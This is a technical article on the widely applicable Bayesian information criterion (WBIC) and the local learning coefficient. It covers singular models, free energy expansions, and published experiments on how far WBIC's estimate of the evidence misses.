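# WBIC and the local learning coefficient as complexity measures for neural networks

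## Evidence, singular models and the learning coefficient

The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) is a method for estimating how well a statistical model as a whole, rather than any one setting of its parameters, accounts for a set of data. Watanabe (2012) introduced it in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* for neural networks and other models on which the older Bayesian information criterion (BIC) fails. Since 2023, researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, have used a localised version of WBIC as a measure of how complex a particular trained network is. Statisticians have found that WBIC tends to overestimate how well the data support a model, most clearly when there is little data. Whether this bias is a problem for the interpretability researchers depends on what each group is trying to measure. Both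 quantities come from the same Bayesian theory.

### Evidence and free energy

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of its parameters w. In a neural network, w is the list of weights. The likelihood of w is the probability that the distribution at w gives to the observed data X₁, …, Xₙ. The prior φ(w) is a distribution over the parameters that the modeller chooses before seeing the data. Bayes' rule multiplies likelihood by prior and divides by a constant, so that the result, the posterior, adds up to one. That constant is the evidence, or marginal likelihood:

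Zₙ = ∫ p(X₁|w) ⋯ p(Xₙ|w) φ(w) dw

It is the probability that the model gives the data after averaging over its prior. Anyone who only wants to fit the model can ignore it, because it is the same for every w. It matters at what MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, called the second level of inference, where the task is to rank whole models against each other. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the evidence, Fₙ = −log Zₙ, so lower is better, and overestimating the evidence is the same mistake as underestimating the free energy. (Logarithms are natural throughout.)

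The averaging penalises complexity. Take a particular sequence of ten coin tosses with five heads. A model with no free parameters, which assumes the coin is fair, gives the sequence probability 1/1024. A more flexible model, which gives equal prior probability to every bias between 0 and 1, includes the fair coin as a special case and so can fit just as well. But its evidence is only 1/2772, because most of the biases it allows make this sequence unlikely. The free energy is 6.93 for the fair-coin model and 7.93 for the flexible one. With nine heads instead of five, the flexible model has the lower free energy, 4.70 compared with 6.93.

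When the posterior has a single peak, MacKay approximates the evidence as the likelihood at the best fit times an "Occam factor", the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. If the prior width for a parameter is 10 and the posterior width is 0.1, the Occam factor is 1/100, which adds about 4.6 to the free energy.

The width of the prior therefore directly affects the evidence. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) stress in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that a vague prior can greatly lower the evidence while the trained model still predicts well, because a modest amount of data may be enough to rule out all the bad parameter settings the prior allowed.

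### BIC, and a network that breaks it

For all but the simplest models nobody can do the integral exactly. Gideon Schwarz's BIC, from 1978, replaces it with two terms that are easy to compute. Write Lₙ(w) for the training loss, meaning the average of −log p(Xᵢ|w) over the data, ŵ for the parameter that minimises it, and d for the number of parameters. Then

Fₙ ≈ n Lₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) log n

Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, set out the conditions for this to work. With enough data, only parameters close to ŵ contribute to the integral. Near ŵ, the log likelihood must be approximately quadratic with a maximum at ŵ, and the prior must be roughly constant. The integral is then Gaussian, with a width in each direction that shrinks like 1/√n. Each of the d parameters therefore contributes a factor of n^(−1/2) to the evidence, which adds ½ log n to the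 free energy, for a total of (d/2) log n.

The quadratic bowl exists only if the model is regular, meaning that different parameters give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere. This matrix measures how fast the distribution changes as the parameters move a little in each direction. A model that breaks either condition is singular. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, a mathematician, summarized both conditions as the requirement that changing the parameter changes the model. Linear regression with independent inputs is regular.

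Neural networks are singular, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose a network with weights a and b outputs abx for input x, the data follow y = sx plus standard normal noise, and the inputs have mean square 1. The expected loss then exceeds its minimum by ½(ab − s)². The settings (a, b) = (2, 3) and (1, 6) give the same function, so the parameters are not identifiable. The Fisher matrix has entries b², ab, ab and a², and its determinant, a²b² − (ab)², is zero for every choice of weights. BIC assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, but this loss is minimized along the whole hyperbola ab = s. If s = 0, the minima form the two axes, and the Fisher matrix is zero at the origin, where they cross.

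More data narrow the valley but do not shorten it, so BIC's penalty grows too fast. If the true slope is zero, the prior is uniform with a and b between −1 and 1, and we ignore sampling noise, the integral is about √(π/2n) · (½ log n + 0.635). Between a thousand data points and a million, the free energy in excess of n times the minimum loss rises by 2.84, from 1.82 to 4.66, while BIC's penalty, with d = 2, rises by 6.91.

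Treating the slope ab as the network's only parameter gives a closer estimate, but it still overstates the penalty, which would rise by 3.45 with d = 1. A uniform prior on a and b concentrates probability on products near zero, and a parameter count doesn't reflect this. Larger networks with nonlinear units usually can't be reparameterized so simply.

Drton and Plummer showed the same failure by simulation in a common model, a mixture of two normal distributions with known variance. It has three parameters, a mixing weight and two means. They drew 200 data sets at each of several sizes between 50 and 100 and computed the evidence for each data set with ten million draws from the prior. When the data came from a genuine two-part mixture, the complexity penalty grew at 1.49 per unit of log n, almost exactly the 3/2 that BIC predicts. When the data came from a single normal distribution, it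 grew at 0.81. The model, prior and number of parameters were the same in both cases, but the model is degenerate when the true distribution is a single normal, meaning that parameters can change there with little or no effect on the loss.

BIC can still be useful for some purposes on singular models, even when it estimates the evidence poorly. Drton and Plummer point out that it remains a standard tool for choosing the number of mixture components, and that in many singular settings it still selects the right model as the sample size grows.

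### Measuring degeneracy by volume

What replaces d/2 is a number that describes the shape of the loss near its minimum. Fix a small tolerance ε and ask how much of parameter space has a loss within ε of the minimum. Call that volume V(ε). In a regular model the low-loss region is a small ellipsoid and V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2). In general, as ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

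The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold. When m is 1, the logarithmic factor disappears. A small λ means the low-loss region shrinks slowly as the loss tolerance decreases, so many parameter settings achieve nearly the lowest loss.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *The Local Learning Coefficient* with two loss surfaces, each with two parameters and a minimum of zero at the origin. For w₁² + w₂², the region with loss at most ε is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1, half the parameter count, as in any regular model.

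For w₁²w₂⁴, the region is a cross with arms along both axes. We restrict both parameters to between −1 and 1 and start with the quarter of this square where both are positive. Where w₂ is below ε^(1/4), every value of w₁ qualifies, which contributes an area of ε^(1/4). Where w₂ is larger, w₁ must be below √ε/w₂², and integrating this bound over w₂ gives an area of ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2). The total area of the four quarters is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). For small ε the first term dominates, so λ = 1/4.

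The areas below are calculated for these two surfaces and for the two-weight network with true slope zero, all within the same square of area 4. The network's loss is written without its factor of ½, which affects only the constant c.

| Tolerance ε | w₁² + w₂² (λ = 1, m = 1) | w₁²w₂⁴ (λ = 1/4, m = 1) | a²b² (λ = 1/2, m = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.031 | 2.13 | 1.32 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00031 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
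| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0000031 | 0.25 | 0.032 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.000000031 | 0.080 | 0.0041 |

At a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the cross still fills 2% of the square. In the network's column, the area shrinks by a factor of 7.7 as the tolerance goes from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸. Under a pure square-root law it would shrink by a factor of 10, and the difference is due to the multiplicity.

*Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) gives two rules that produce the same answers without integration. If the loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, its learning coefficient is the sum of theirs. If it is a product of such terms, its coefficient is the smallest of theirs. For example, w² has coefficient 1/2 and w⁴ has 1/4, so w₁² + w₂² has 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and w₁²w₂⁴ has 1/4. Both factors of a²b² have coefficient 1/2, so the product also has 1/2, and its multiplicity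 is 2 because two factors share the smallest value. The losses of real models rarely have these simple forms, but a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that some change of coordinates turns the loss near its minimum, piece by piece, into a product of powers. Mathematicians have used this to find λ for a fair number of models, usually with much work.

λ does not measure curvature. The surface 100w₁² + w₂² is much steeper than w₁² + w₂² in one direction, but both have λ = 1; the extra steepness changes only the constant c. This distinguishes the learning coefficient from the many measures of how "sharp" or "flat" a minimum is. But because λ describes the limit as the tolerance goes to zero, it can be misleading at larger tolerances. The surface w₁² + 0.000001w₂² is regular, with λ = 1, yet at any tolerance well above a millionth, its low-loss region is a strip across the square and shrinks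 as though λ were 1/2. The LessWrong post *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it* similarly argues that the degeneracy measured in realistic learning is much stronger than the exact singularities of real networks would predict.

### The free energy expansion

The step from volume to evidence is short. Write w₀ for a parameter that minimises the expected loss, and K(w) for the amount by which the expected loss at w exceeds that minimum. Apart from sampling noise, the evidence is exp(−n Lₙ(w₀)) times the average of exp(−nK(w)) over the prior. A parameter with K(w) far above 1/n adds almost nothing to that average, and one with K(w) far below 1/n adds its full share. The average is therefore about as large as the volume at tolerance 1/n, which is n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1) up to a constant. Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's expansion, here as it stands in his 2012 paper and again,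 with proofs and context, in Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*:

Fₙ = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

The term n Lₙ(w₀) is the misfit that remains at the model's best parameter. It grows in proportion to n, so with enough data a model that fits better will have higher evidence than one that fits worse, whatever their complexity.

The term λ log n is the complexity penalty. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives BIC as a special case. In a singular model, λ is smaller than d/2, provided the prior does not vanish at the singular points.

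The log log n term subtracts a small amount that depends on the multiplicity. For the two-weight network, when the number of data points increases from a thousand to a million, λ log n rises by 3.45 and the subtracted amount rises by 0.69. The expansion therefore predicts a net rise of 2.76, compared with 2.84 from the direct calculation.

The last term neither grows with n nor vanishes. It varies randomly between data sets and also depends on the prior's width. In a regular model, making a flat prior ten times wider in every direction lowers the evidence by a factor of 10^d and raises the free energy by 2.3d, but leaves λ unchanged. At n = 100, the whole complexity term, (d/2) log n, is also 2.3d. So with few data and a vague prior, the term that the theory treats as a constant can be as large as the complexity term.

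The expansion also requires that the parameters lie in a bounded region, that the log likelihood ratio be analytic in the parameters, and that its variance not be too large compared with its mean. The last condition holds if the model contains the true distribution or is regular for it, but it can fail otherwise. Lau and colleagues concede that it is unclear how reasonable this condition is for networks trained on real data.

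λ is also hard to use in practice because, as the mixture experiment showed, it depends on the unknown true distribution. Drton and Plummer proposed a modified BIC that averages over the possible values of λ, which works only where mathematicians have already computed them. Watanabe proposed WBIC, which averages the training loss over a softened version of the posterior and does not require knowing λ.

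### Two jobs for one criterion

A statistician can use a criterion of this kind to estimate the evidence and choose between models. The choice depends on the difference between two free energies, which must be estimated accurately because an error of 3 makes the ratio of the evidences wrong by a factor of 20. In *Some comments about A Bayesian criterion for singular models*, Robert and Rousseau (2016) asked why anyone who wants the evidence should settle for an approximation instead of computing the evidence itself. The usual answer is that this takes too much computation, which is fair for large models. But their question still sets the standard for judging an approximation, which is how close it comes to the true value.

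Lotfi and colleagues argue that the evidence is the right quantity for testing a hypothesis as it stood before the data came in, but that even its exact value is only loosely connected with how well a trained model will predict. They found cases among trained neural networks where higher evidence went with worse generalisation.

The other task is to measure the complexity of one trained network. The evidence alone cannot do this because it is an average over all settings of the weights. Two networks with the same architecture, prior and training data have the same evidence, even if training led them to different weights. Lau and colleagues therefore apply the volume law in a small ball around w*, the minimum that training reached. The exponent there is the local learning coefficient (LLC). It describes one point in a class of functions, while older complexity measures from learning theory,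 such as the VC dimension, describe the whole class.

The LLC measures how complex a function's implementation is in a given architecture, which can be low even when the function itself is complex. Lau and colleagues show this with a model that has a single weight w and blends two functions, w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is as simple as the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. The LLC is 1/2 at w = 1, where the model computes the identity, and 1/16 at w = 0, where it computes the lookup table. The table is simpler by this measure because the model can implement it with less precision in its weight.

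Model comparison and interpretability both use the same expansion of the free energy. In a 2024 review, Watanabe divides parameter space into regions, each with its own minimum loss and its own λ, and shows that the total free energy is, to leading order, that of the best region. Suppose one region has a loss lower by 0.01 per data point and a λ higher by 5. The region with the lower λ dominates the posterior until 0.01n exceeds 5 log n, at about 4,200 data points, after which the region with the lower loss dominates. Statisticians comparing models want the total free energy, while interpretability researchers want the λ of the region where training ended, which they estimate by taking a localised WBIC, subtracting the loss at w* and rescaling the difference.

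WBIC and the estimator of the local learning coefficient use the same average over a tempered posterior. WBIC has a known tendency to overestimate the evidence, but it is unclear whether this makes it a poor measure of a trained network's complexity. An error that would ruin a comparison of models might be harmless after division by log n, or if every network in the comparison shares it. It might also account for most of the estimator's value.

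## How WBIC estimates the evidence from one tempered posterior

The derivation of WBIC from the evidence integral is exact except for the last step, which replaces an unknown number with a limiting value.

### The path from prior to posterior

If we raise the likelihood to a power β before multiplying it by the prior, Bayes' rule gives the tempered posterior, also called the power posterior:

p_β(w) = exp(−βn Lₙ(w)) φ(w) / Z(β), with Z(β) = ∫ exp(−βn Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

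Here n Lₙ(w) is minus the log likelihood, and β is the inverse temperature, a name from physics. The tempered posterior is the prior at β = 0 and the ordinary posterior at β = 1. For β between 0 and 1, parameters that fit badly keep more weight than they would in the ordinary posterior. Plummer (2026) points out in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* that changing β changes only how heavily the likelihood is weighted relative to the prior, and leaves the likelihood surface as it is.

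Z(0) is 1, because the prior adds up to one, and Z(1) is the evidence. The log evidence is therefore the total change in log Z(β) along the path. Its rate of change is

d/dβ log Z(β) = (1/Z(β)) ∫ (−n Lₙ(w)) exp(−βn Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw = −E_β[n Lₙ(w)]

where E_β means the average over the tempered posterior. So the log evidence is the integral of the expected log likelihood as β goes from 0 to 1. With the signs reversed, this is

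Fₙ = ∫₀¹ E_β[n Lₙ(w)] dβ

This is the thermodynamic identity. In *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, Friel, McKeone and colleagues (2016) trace the technique to John Kirkwood's 1935 work on fluid mixtures. The identity is exact for both regular and singular models, as long as the prior is proper.

### The one temperature that would be enough

The average loss falls as β rises. Its slope is minus the variance of n Lₙ(w) under the tempered posterior, and a variance is positive unless the loss is the same everywhere. Since β runs over an interval of length one, the area under the curve equals its average height. By the mean value theorem a continuous curve reaches its average height somewhere, and a falling curve does so only once. So there is exactly one inverse temperature t*, between 0 and 1, at which

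Fₙ = E_{t*}[n Lₙ(w)]

If t* were known, a single average would give the free energy. But t* depends on the model, the prior and the data set, so it is random.

Vitoratou and Ntzoufras (2013), in *Thermodynamic assessment of probability distribution divergencies and Bayesian model comparison*, found a geometric meaning for it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) distance from a distribution p to a distribution q is the average, under p, of log(p/q). The tempered posterior at t* is equally far in this sense from the prior and from the posterior. To see why, take its distance from the prior and subtract its distance from the posterior. The tempered posterior itself cancels, and what remains is the average of log(posterior/prior), which is the log likelihood minus the log evidence. At any β, then,

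Fₙ − E_β[n Lₙ(w)] = KL(p_β, prior) − KL(p_β, posterior)

The right-hand side is zero at β = t*. At any other β, it equals the error from using that β in place of t*. If β is too large, the tempered posterior is too close to the ordinary posterior, and the average loss underestimates the free energy.

### Why 1/log n

The volume law suggests where t* should lie. When the multiplicity is 1, the volume of parameter space with excess loss near K is proportional to K^(λ−1). Tempering multiplies this by exp(−nβK), so nβK follows a gamma distribution with mean λ. The excess nK therefore averages λ/β. *Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics* (2026) describes this term as a thermal correction to the loss.

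This approximation holds for β down to about 1/n, where the prior stops the average from rising further. The area under λ/β between 1/n and 1 is λ log n, which is the complexity penalty in the free energy. λ/β equals this penalty when β = 1/log n. The learning coefficient λ cancels, so finding the temperature doesn't require knowing it.

Watanabe made this rigorous by proving that t* log n tends to 1 in probability as n grows. He then defined WBIC as the average at the limiting temperature:

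WBIC = E_β[n Lₙ(w)], with β = 1/log n

The free energy exactly equals the average loss only at t*, so WBIC's accuracy depends on how far 1/log n lies from t* and on how steep the curve is there. *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (2026) states that the two are equal at exactly the temperature 1/log n, but that result holds only in the limit.

### A model with exact answers

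Suppose the data are normal with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and the prior for θ is normal with mean m and variance v. Write x̄ for the sample mean. The lowest possible value of n Lₙ is then (n/2) log 2π + ½ Σ(Xᵢ − x̄)². Friel and colleagues give exact formulas for the log evidence and for the tempered average. With the signs converted, the amounts above that minimum are

- free energy: ½ log(1 + nv) + n(x̄ − m)² / (2(1 + nv))
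- tempered average: nv / (2(1 + nvβ)) + n(x̄ − m)² / (2(1 + nvβ)²)

Integrating the second expression over β from 0 to 1 gives the first, consistent with the thermodynamic identity. Setting β = 1/log n in the second expression gives WBIC.

Take n = 50, v = 1 and a sample mean equal to m. The table follows the tempered posterior from prior to posterior.

| β | Standard deviation of θ | Average n Lₙ above its minimum | KL distance to prior | KL distance to posterior |
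|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (prior) | 1.00 | 25.00 | 0 | 23.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 4.17 | 0.48 | 2.68 |
| 0.234 (t*) | 0.28 | 1.97 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.256 (1/log n) | 0.27 | 1.81 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.15 | 0.14 |
| 1 (posterior) | 0.14 | 0.49 | 1.48 | 0 |

The exact penalty is 1.97 and WBIC gives 1.81. The shortfall of 0.15 is the difference between the two KL distances in the fourth row. The temperatures differ by only 0.021, but the curve falls by about 7 per unit of β there. This error multiplies the evidence estimate by 1.16, which is harmless for most purposes.

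When x̄ = m, the optimal temperature is t* = 1/log(1 + nv) − 1/(nv), which depends on the data only through their number, n. This explains why Friel and colleagues, in simulations with v = 1, found that the gap between t* and 1/log n was identical for every data set of a given size once they had centred the data on the prior mean.

The formula also shows that t* log n can approach its limit slowly. With v = 1, it is 0.92 at 50 data points and 0.99 at a thousand, but with v = 100, it is 0.46 at 50 data points and only 0.75 at a million.

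### What WBIC converges to

Watanabe's main theorem gives the expansion

WBIC = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n + Uₙ √(λ log n / 2) + O(1)

where w₀ again minimises the expected loss. Uₙ is a random variable with mean zero that becomes normally distributed as n grows, and its variance is below 1 if the model contains the true distribution.

The first two terms match those of the free energy, so WBIC's penalty has the correct coefficient on log n, even in a singular model. Its ratio to the true penalty tends to 1, but the difference between them need not shrink. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, gives the error for a single data set as order √log n in singular models and constant order in regular ones.

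The random term averages to zero over data sets, which leaves an error of at most order log log n. The error can be that large because the free energy contains the term −(m − 1) log log n, where m is here the multiplicity, and WBIC has no matching term. For example, the two-weight network with true slope zero has multiplicity 2. Again without sampling noise, its exact penalty is 1.82 at a thousand data points and 4.66 at a million, while WBIC's is 2.35 and 5.80. WBIC therefore underestimates the evidence in this model, whereas statisticians usually report that it overestimates it.

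The random term disappears in many models. Whether it does depends on a property that Watanabe calls parity. For example, if the data are normal with true mean 0, the model allows any mean θ, and the sample mean is slightly positive, then positive values of θ look better than they should and negative values look worse by the same amount. The tempered posterior covers both sides, so the two effects cancel in the average. If the mean is instead written as b², the model allows only means of zero or more. No negative means balance the positive ones, so the sampling error stays in the average.

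In general, Hironaka's theorem lets us write the excess loss as a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂) ⋯, and the sampling noise enters through its square root, u₁^(k₁) u₂^(k₂) ⋯. If one of the coordinates that determine λ has an odd k, the root changes sign there and the noise cancels, so Uₙ = 0. Watanabe calls this case odd parity. Regular models have odd parity if the best parameter lies inside the parameter region and has positive prior density. Reduced rank regression, a linear network with one hidden layer, also has odd parity. But Watanabe gives an example of a small neural network with three weights, λ = 3/4 and even parity, so the random term Uₙ cannot be ruled out for networks.

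For the model with mean b², λ = 1/4 if the prior on b is flat near zero. To leading order, the random term then has a standard deviation of 0.63 at a thousand data points, where the penalty λ log n is 1.73. At a million data points, the standard deviation is 0.89 and the penalty is 3.45. The noise shrinks relative to the penalty, but at a million points its standard deviation is still about a quarter of the penalty.

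For regular models, Watanabe proved a sharper result:

WBIC = n Lₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) log n + a term that tends to zero

This is BIC, so in a regular model with plenty of data, WBIC has no advantage over BIC and takes longer to compute. Like BIC, it does not capture terms of constant order, such as the effect of the prior's width.

The formula for regular models uses the training loss at ŵ, the best fit to the sample, while the general formula uses the loss at w₀. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, n Lₙ(w₀) exceeds n Lₙ(ŵ) by d/2 on average. The gap can be much larger in a singular model, and Watanabe warns against replacing one loss with the other.

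### The assumptions

The theorem needs independent data from one distribution and the same conditions as the free energy expansion, which in their exact form are:

- The parameters lie in a compact region, meaning one that is bounded and includes its edge, and analytic functions define that edge.
- The prior is the product of a non-negative analytic function and a positive smooth one.
- The log likelihood ratio f(x, w) = log p(x|w₀) − log p(x|w) is analytic in w and has finite moments up to at least the sixth.
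- Its variance is relatively finite: near the minimum, the mean of f is at least some fixed positive multiple of the mean of f².

The first condition matters least in practice. A normal prior violates it by spreading over the whole line, yet the exact formulas above behave as the theorem predicts, and Watanabe's experiments also used a normal prior. The analyticity condition excludes more models. A network of rectified linear units does not, in general, meet it as written, because the network has kinks where a unit switches on.

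In the normal-mean model with true mean zero, f has mean θ²/2 and mean square close to θ², so the last condition holds with a multiple of just under ½. It fails when the data are points in the plane with standard normal noise around (0, ½) and the model allows only means on the parabola (θ, θ²), which does not pass through (0, ½). The best choice is θ = 0. Because the true mean is the parabola's centre of curvature at the origin, the expected loss rises only as θ⁴/2, while the mean square of f is still about θ².

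Noise then dominates the signal near the minimum. For example, if the first coordinate of a million data points averages one standard error from zero and the second averages ½, the lowest value of n Lₙ is about 60 below n Lₙ(w₀), whereas λ log n is 3.5. The expansion then describes neither the free energy nor WBIC. The Fisher information of this model is positive everywhere, so inspecting the model alone would not reveal the problem.

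Watanabe also assumes that all the best parameters give the same distribution. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020) shows that the free energy has additional terms when several distributions in the model approximate the true one equally well. The assumption that the data are identically distributed is easier to relax. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the free energy formula to data that are not identically distributed, with an analogue of the variance condition.

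### One run instead of many

WBIC is computed in practice by drawing parameters from the tempered posterior with a Markov chain, which moves through parameter space in random steps and spends time in each region in proportion to its probability. Watanabe demonstrated this on reduced rank regression with six inputs, six outputs and a true rank of 3. For each candidate model, he ran one chain, discarded the first 50,000 steps and averaged the loss over 2,000 parameters taken 100 steps apart. WBIC was lowest for the rank 3 model in all 100 data sets of 500 points.

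The alternative is to estimate the whole curve with a separate chain at each of many temperatures and add up the area. This method needs no asymptotic theory, but the temperatures must be well placed. In the normal-mean example, 46% of the area lies below β = 0.1, so most of the chains should run at small β, near the prior. *Estimating the evidence* (2011) calls the choice of temperatures an immediate difficulty of the approach.

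Friel, Hurn and Wyse (2012), in *Improving power posterior estimation of statistical evidence*, tested how many temperatures an accurate estimate needs. They used a linear regression on 42 pine specimens, for which the exact evidence is known, and ran 10,000 steps at each temperature. Joining the points with straight lines overestimated the free energy by 0.66 with 10 temperatures, 0.16 with 20 and 0.006 with 100, because the curve is convex and the lines lie above it. The slope of the curve is minus a variance that can be estimated from the same chains. Using the slope to correct the area reduced the error with 10 temperatures to about 0.10 and added less than 1% to the running time.

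Friel, McKeone and colleagues report that, for a logistic regression on 532 people, WBIC took 17 times as long as the simplest approximation, which fits a normal distribution to the posterior. The many-temperature method took 184 times as long as that approximation, and nested sampling, another general method, took 808 times as long. WBIC was thus about eleven times faster than the many-temperature method. For a large neural network, where running even one chain takes a lot of computation, this difference could determine whether the calculation is possible.

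*An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku, 2025) also uses the same chain to estimate WAIC, a related criterion for the loss on new data that normally needs its own run at β = 1. When both are multiplied by n, the paper's bound on the error grows like √log n, while the complexity term in WAIC stays at λ. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the estimate can distinguish between models that fit about equally well.

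Sampling at a single temperature could in principle be more accurate than sampling at many, as well as needing less computation. For the normal-mean model, Friel, McKeone and colleagues compared two idealised estimators, one that samples only at t* and one that distributes its samples optimally over all temperatures. The single-temperature estimator had lower variance in every case they tried, sometimes by orders of magnitude at 10,000 data points, because the other must also sample near the prior, where the likelihood varies enormously. However, t* is rarely known, and Vitoratou and Ntzoufras's procedure for estimating it starts by sampling at the whole ladder of temperatures, which already gives an estimate of the evidence.

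## How far WBIC misses the evidence in experiments

According to the theory, WBIC's average error stays bounded, or nearly so, as the amount of data grows, but this doesn't determine whether the error is a tenth of a log unit or ten. Friel and colleagues measured the error in four models: the normal mean, a linear regression, a logistic regression and a mixture of normal distributions. They first used fairly weak priors, then unit information priors, which carry as much information as a single observation.

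Their figures appear here as free energies. The error is the free energy minus WBIC, so a positive error means that WBIC overestimates the evidence. An error of 1 means that its estimate is 2.7 times the true value.

| Model and prior | Data points | Free energy | WBIC | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine, density, weak prior | 42 | 310.13 | 308.34 | 1.79 |
| Pine, adjusted density, weak prior | 42 | 301.70 | 299.84 | 1.86 |
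| Diabetes, 5 coefficients, weak prior | 532 | 257.23 | 251.49 | 5.74 |
| Diabetes, 6 coefficients, weak prior | 532 | 259.86 | 253.49 | 6.37 |
| Pine, density, "unit information" | 42 | 327.23 | 331.04 | −3.81 |
| Pine, adjusted density, "unit information" | 42 | 324.93 | 329.54 | −4.61 |
| Diabetes, 5 coefficients, "unit information" | 532 | 244.34 | 244.34 | 0.00 |
| Diabetes, 6 coefficients, "unit information" | 532 | 242.96 | 242.96 | 0.00 |

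### Weak priors

Friel and colleagues used 50 data points from a standard normal distribution and gave the unknown mean a prior variance of 10, then 100, then 1,000. WBIC overestimated the evidence by more each time. The exact formulas for this model give errors of 1.17, 2.30 and 3.45. As the prior widens, the complexity penalty in the free energy rises from 3.11 to 5.41, while WBIC's penalty stays between 1.94 and 1.96.

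They also tried a prior with variance 1, centred on 1 when the true mean was 0. They describe the result as particularly bad and getting worse with sample size. By the exact formulas, the error at a thousand data points is 0.50 log units, compared with 0.02 when the prior is centred correctly. But the error then levels off, and is still 0.50 at ten thousand.

The linear regression uses the 42 pine specimens again. One model predicts a specimen's strength from its density, and the other from its density adjusted for resin. Each has an intercept, a slope and a noise variance. The prior is weak, equivalent to about 0.06 of an observation for the intercept and 0.3 for the slope, and its form allows the free energy to be calculated exactly. WBIC overestimates the evidence by a factor of about six in both models. It used an inverse temperature of 0.267, but a value of about 0.19 would have given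 the correct evidence.

*On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Imai, 2019) repeated the pine experiment with a different sampler and a thousand runs, and found errors of 2.04 and 2.38. These differ from the original results by many times the sampling error reported for either set. The error can be calculated directly, without a sampler, because *bf.pines JAGS analysis* lists the measurements and the tempered average also has a closed form under this prior. It is just under 2 for both models. The overestimate is therefore real, but the second decimal in the published figures means little, and Imai's figure for the adjusted-density model is more than 0.4 too high.

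Under a weak prior, WBIC's largest error was in the logistic regression. The data record diabetes in 532 Pima women, with seven possible predictors such as glucose concentration and body mass index. Friel and colleagues compared the two models that a preliminary search had ranked highest. One has a constant and four predictors, and the other adds age. Each coefficient had a normal prior with variance 100, which is very wide for standardised predictors.

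No exact free energy is available for this model, so the values in the table come from Chib and Jeliazkov's method, which estimates the posterior density at one parameter value and computes the evidence from it. These values agree to within 0.03 with those from a normal approximation to the posterior. Even with five hundred data points, WBIC overestimates the evidence by factors of about 300 and 600, an error of a little over 1 per coefficient in the log evidence.

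### Mixtures

These regressions are regular models, for which BIC would have been adequate. Friel and colleagues used the mixture to test WBIC on a singular model, the kind it was designed for. They simulated 50 data sets from three normal distributions with means −5, 0 and 5 and variance 1, at 50 and at 1,000 data points, and plotted WBIC against an estimate of the evidence from 40 temperatures. WBIC again tended to overestimate the evidence, though they give no numbers for the size of the error.

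The experiment is a weaker test than it looks, for two reasons. First, the three components are far enough apart to distinguish easily, so a three-component mixture fitted to them behaves locally like a regular model, apart from the freedom to relabel the components. Drton and Plummer's genuine two-part mixture behaved the same way. Second, the reference values may be inaccurate. In the diabetes regression, the many-temperature method underestimated the evidence by 3.7 and 4.2 log units, and a similar error in the mixture experiment would make WBIC look worse than it is.

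Imai ran a better test, fitting a two-component mixture with known variance to data from a single normal distribution, where the model is truly degenerate and λ is 3/4. He drew a thousand data sets at each sample size and computed the evidence from ten million draws from the prior. WBIC's average error was 0.96 at 50 data points and 1.03 at 200. An error of constant order would be expected to behave this way, since it does not shrink as the data grow. The penalty λ log n, which is the reason to compute WBIC, is 2.9 at 50 points and 4.0 at 200, so the error was about a third of the penalty at the smaller size and a quarter at the larger.

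### The "unit information" priors

Friel and colleagues conclude that WBIC performs adequately with informative priors and suggest that it could be useful with unit information priors in particular. The diabetes results appear to support this, since an error of about 6 falls to zero to two decimal places. The pine results do not, because WBIC underestimates the evidence there by factors of about 45 and 100, which also shows that it does not always overestimate. Friel and colleagues attribute the poor pine result to the small sample.

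The priors explain both results better. For the diabetes data, the printed prior is centred at each model's maximum likelihood estimate and has covariance (XᵀX)⁻¹/n, where X is the table of predictors. In a logistic regression, one observation supplies on average at most XᵀX/(4n) of information, so a prior equivalent to one observation would have a covariance of at least 4n(XᵀX)⁻¹. The printed covariance is smaller than that bound by a factor of 4n², or 1.1 million. The prior is therefore equivalent to more than a million observations, while the data contain 532, so the coefficients barely move. The loss is then almost the same at every temperature, and any competent method returns that value.

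The reported sampling errors support the same conclusion. Over 20 runs, WBIC's standard error for the smaller model was 0.63 under the weak prior and 0.0011 under the new one. Adding one observation's worth of information could not reduce the error that much, because the tempered data already count as 85 observations. A true unit information prior with the same centre would leave WBIC about 0.2 too low in this problem.

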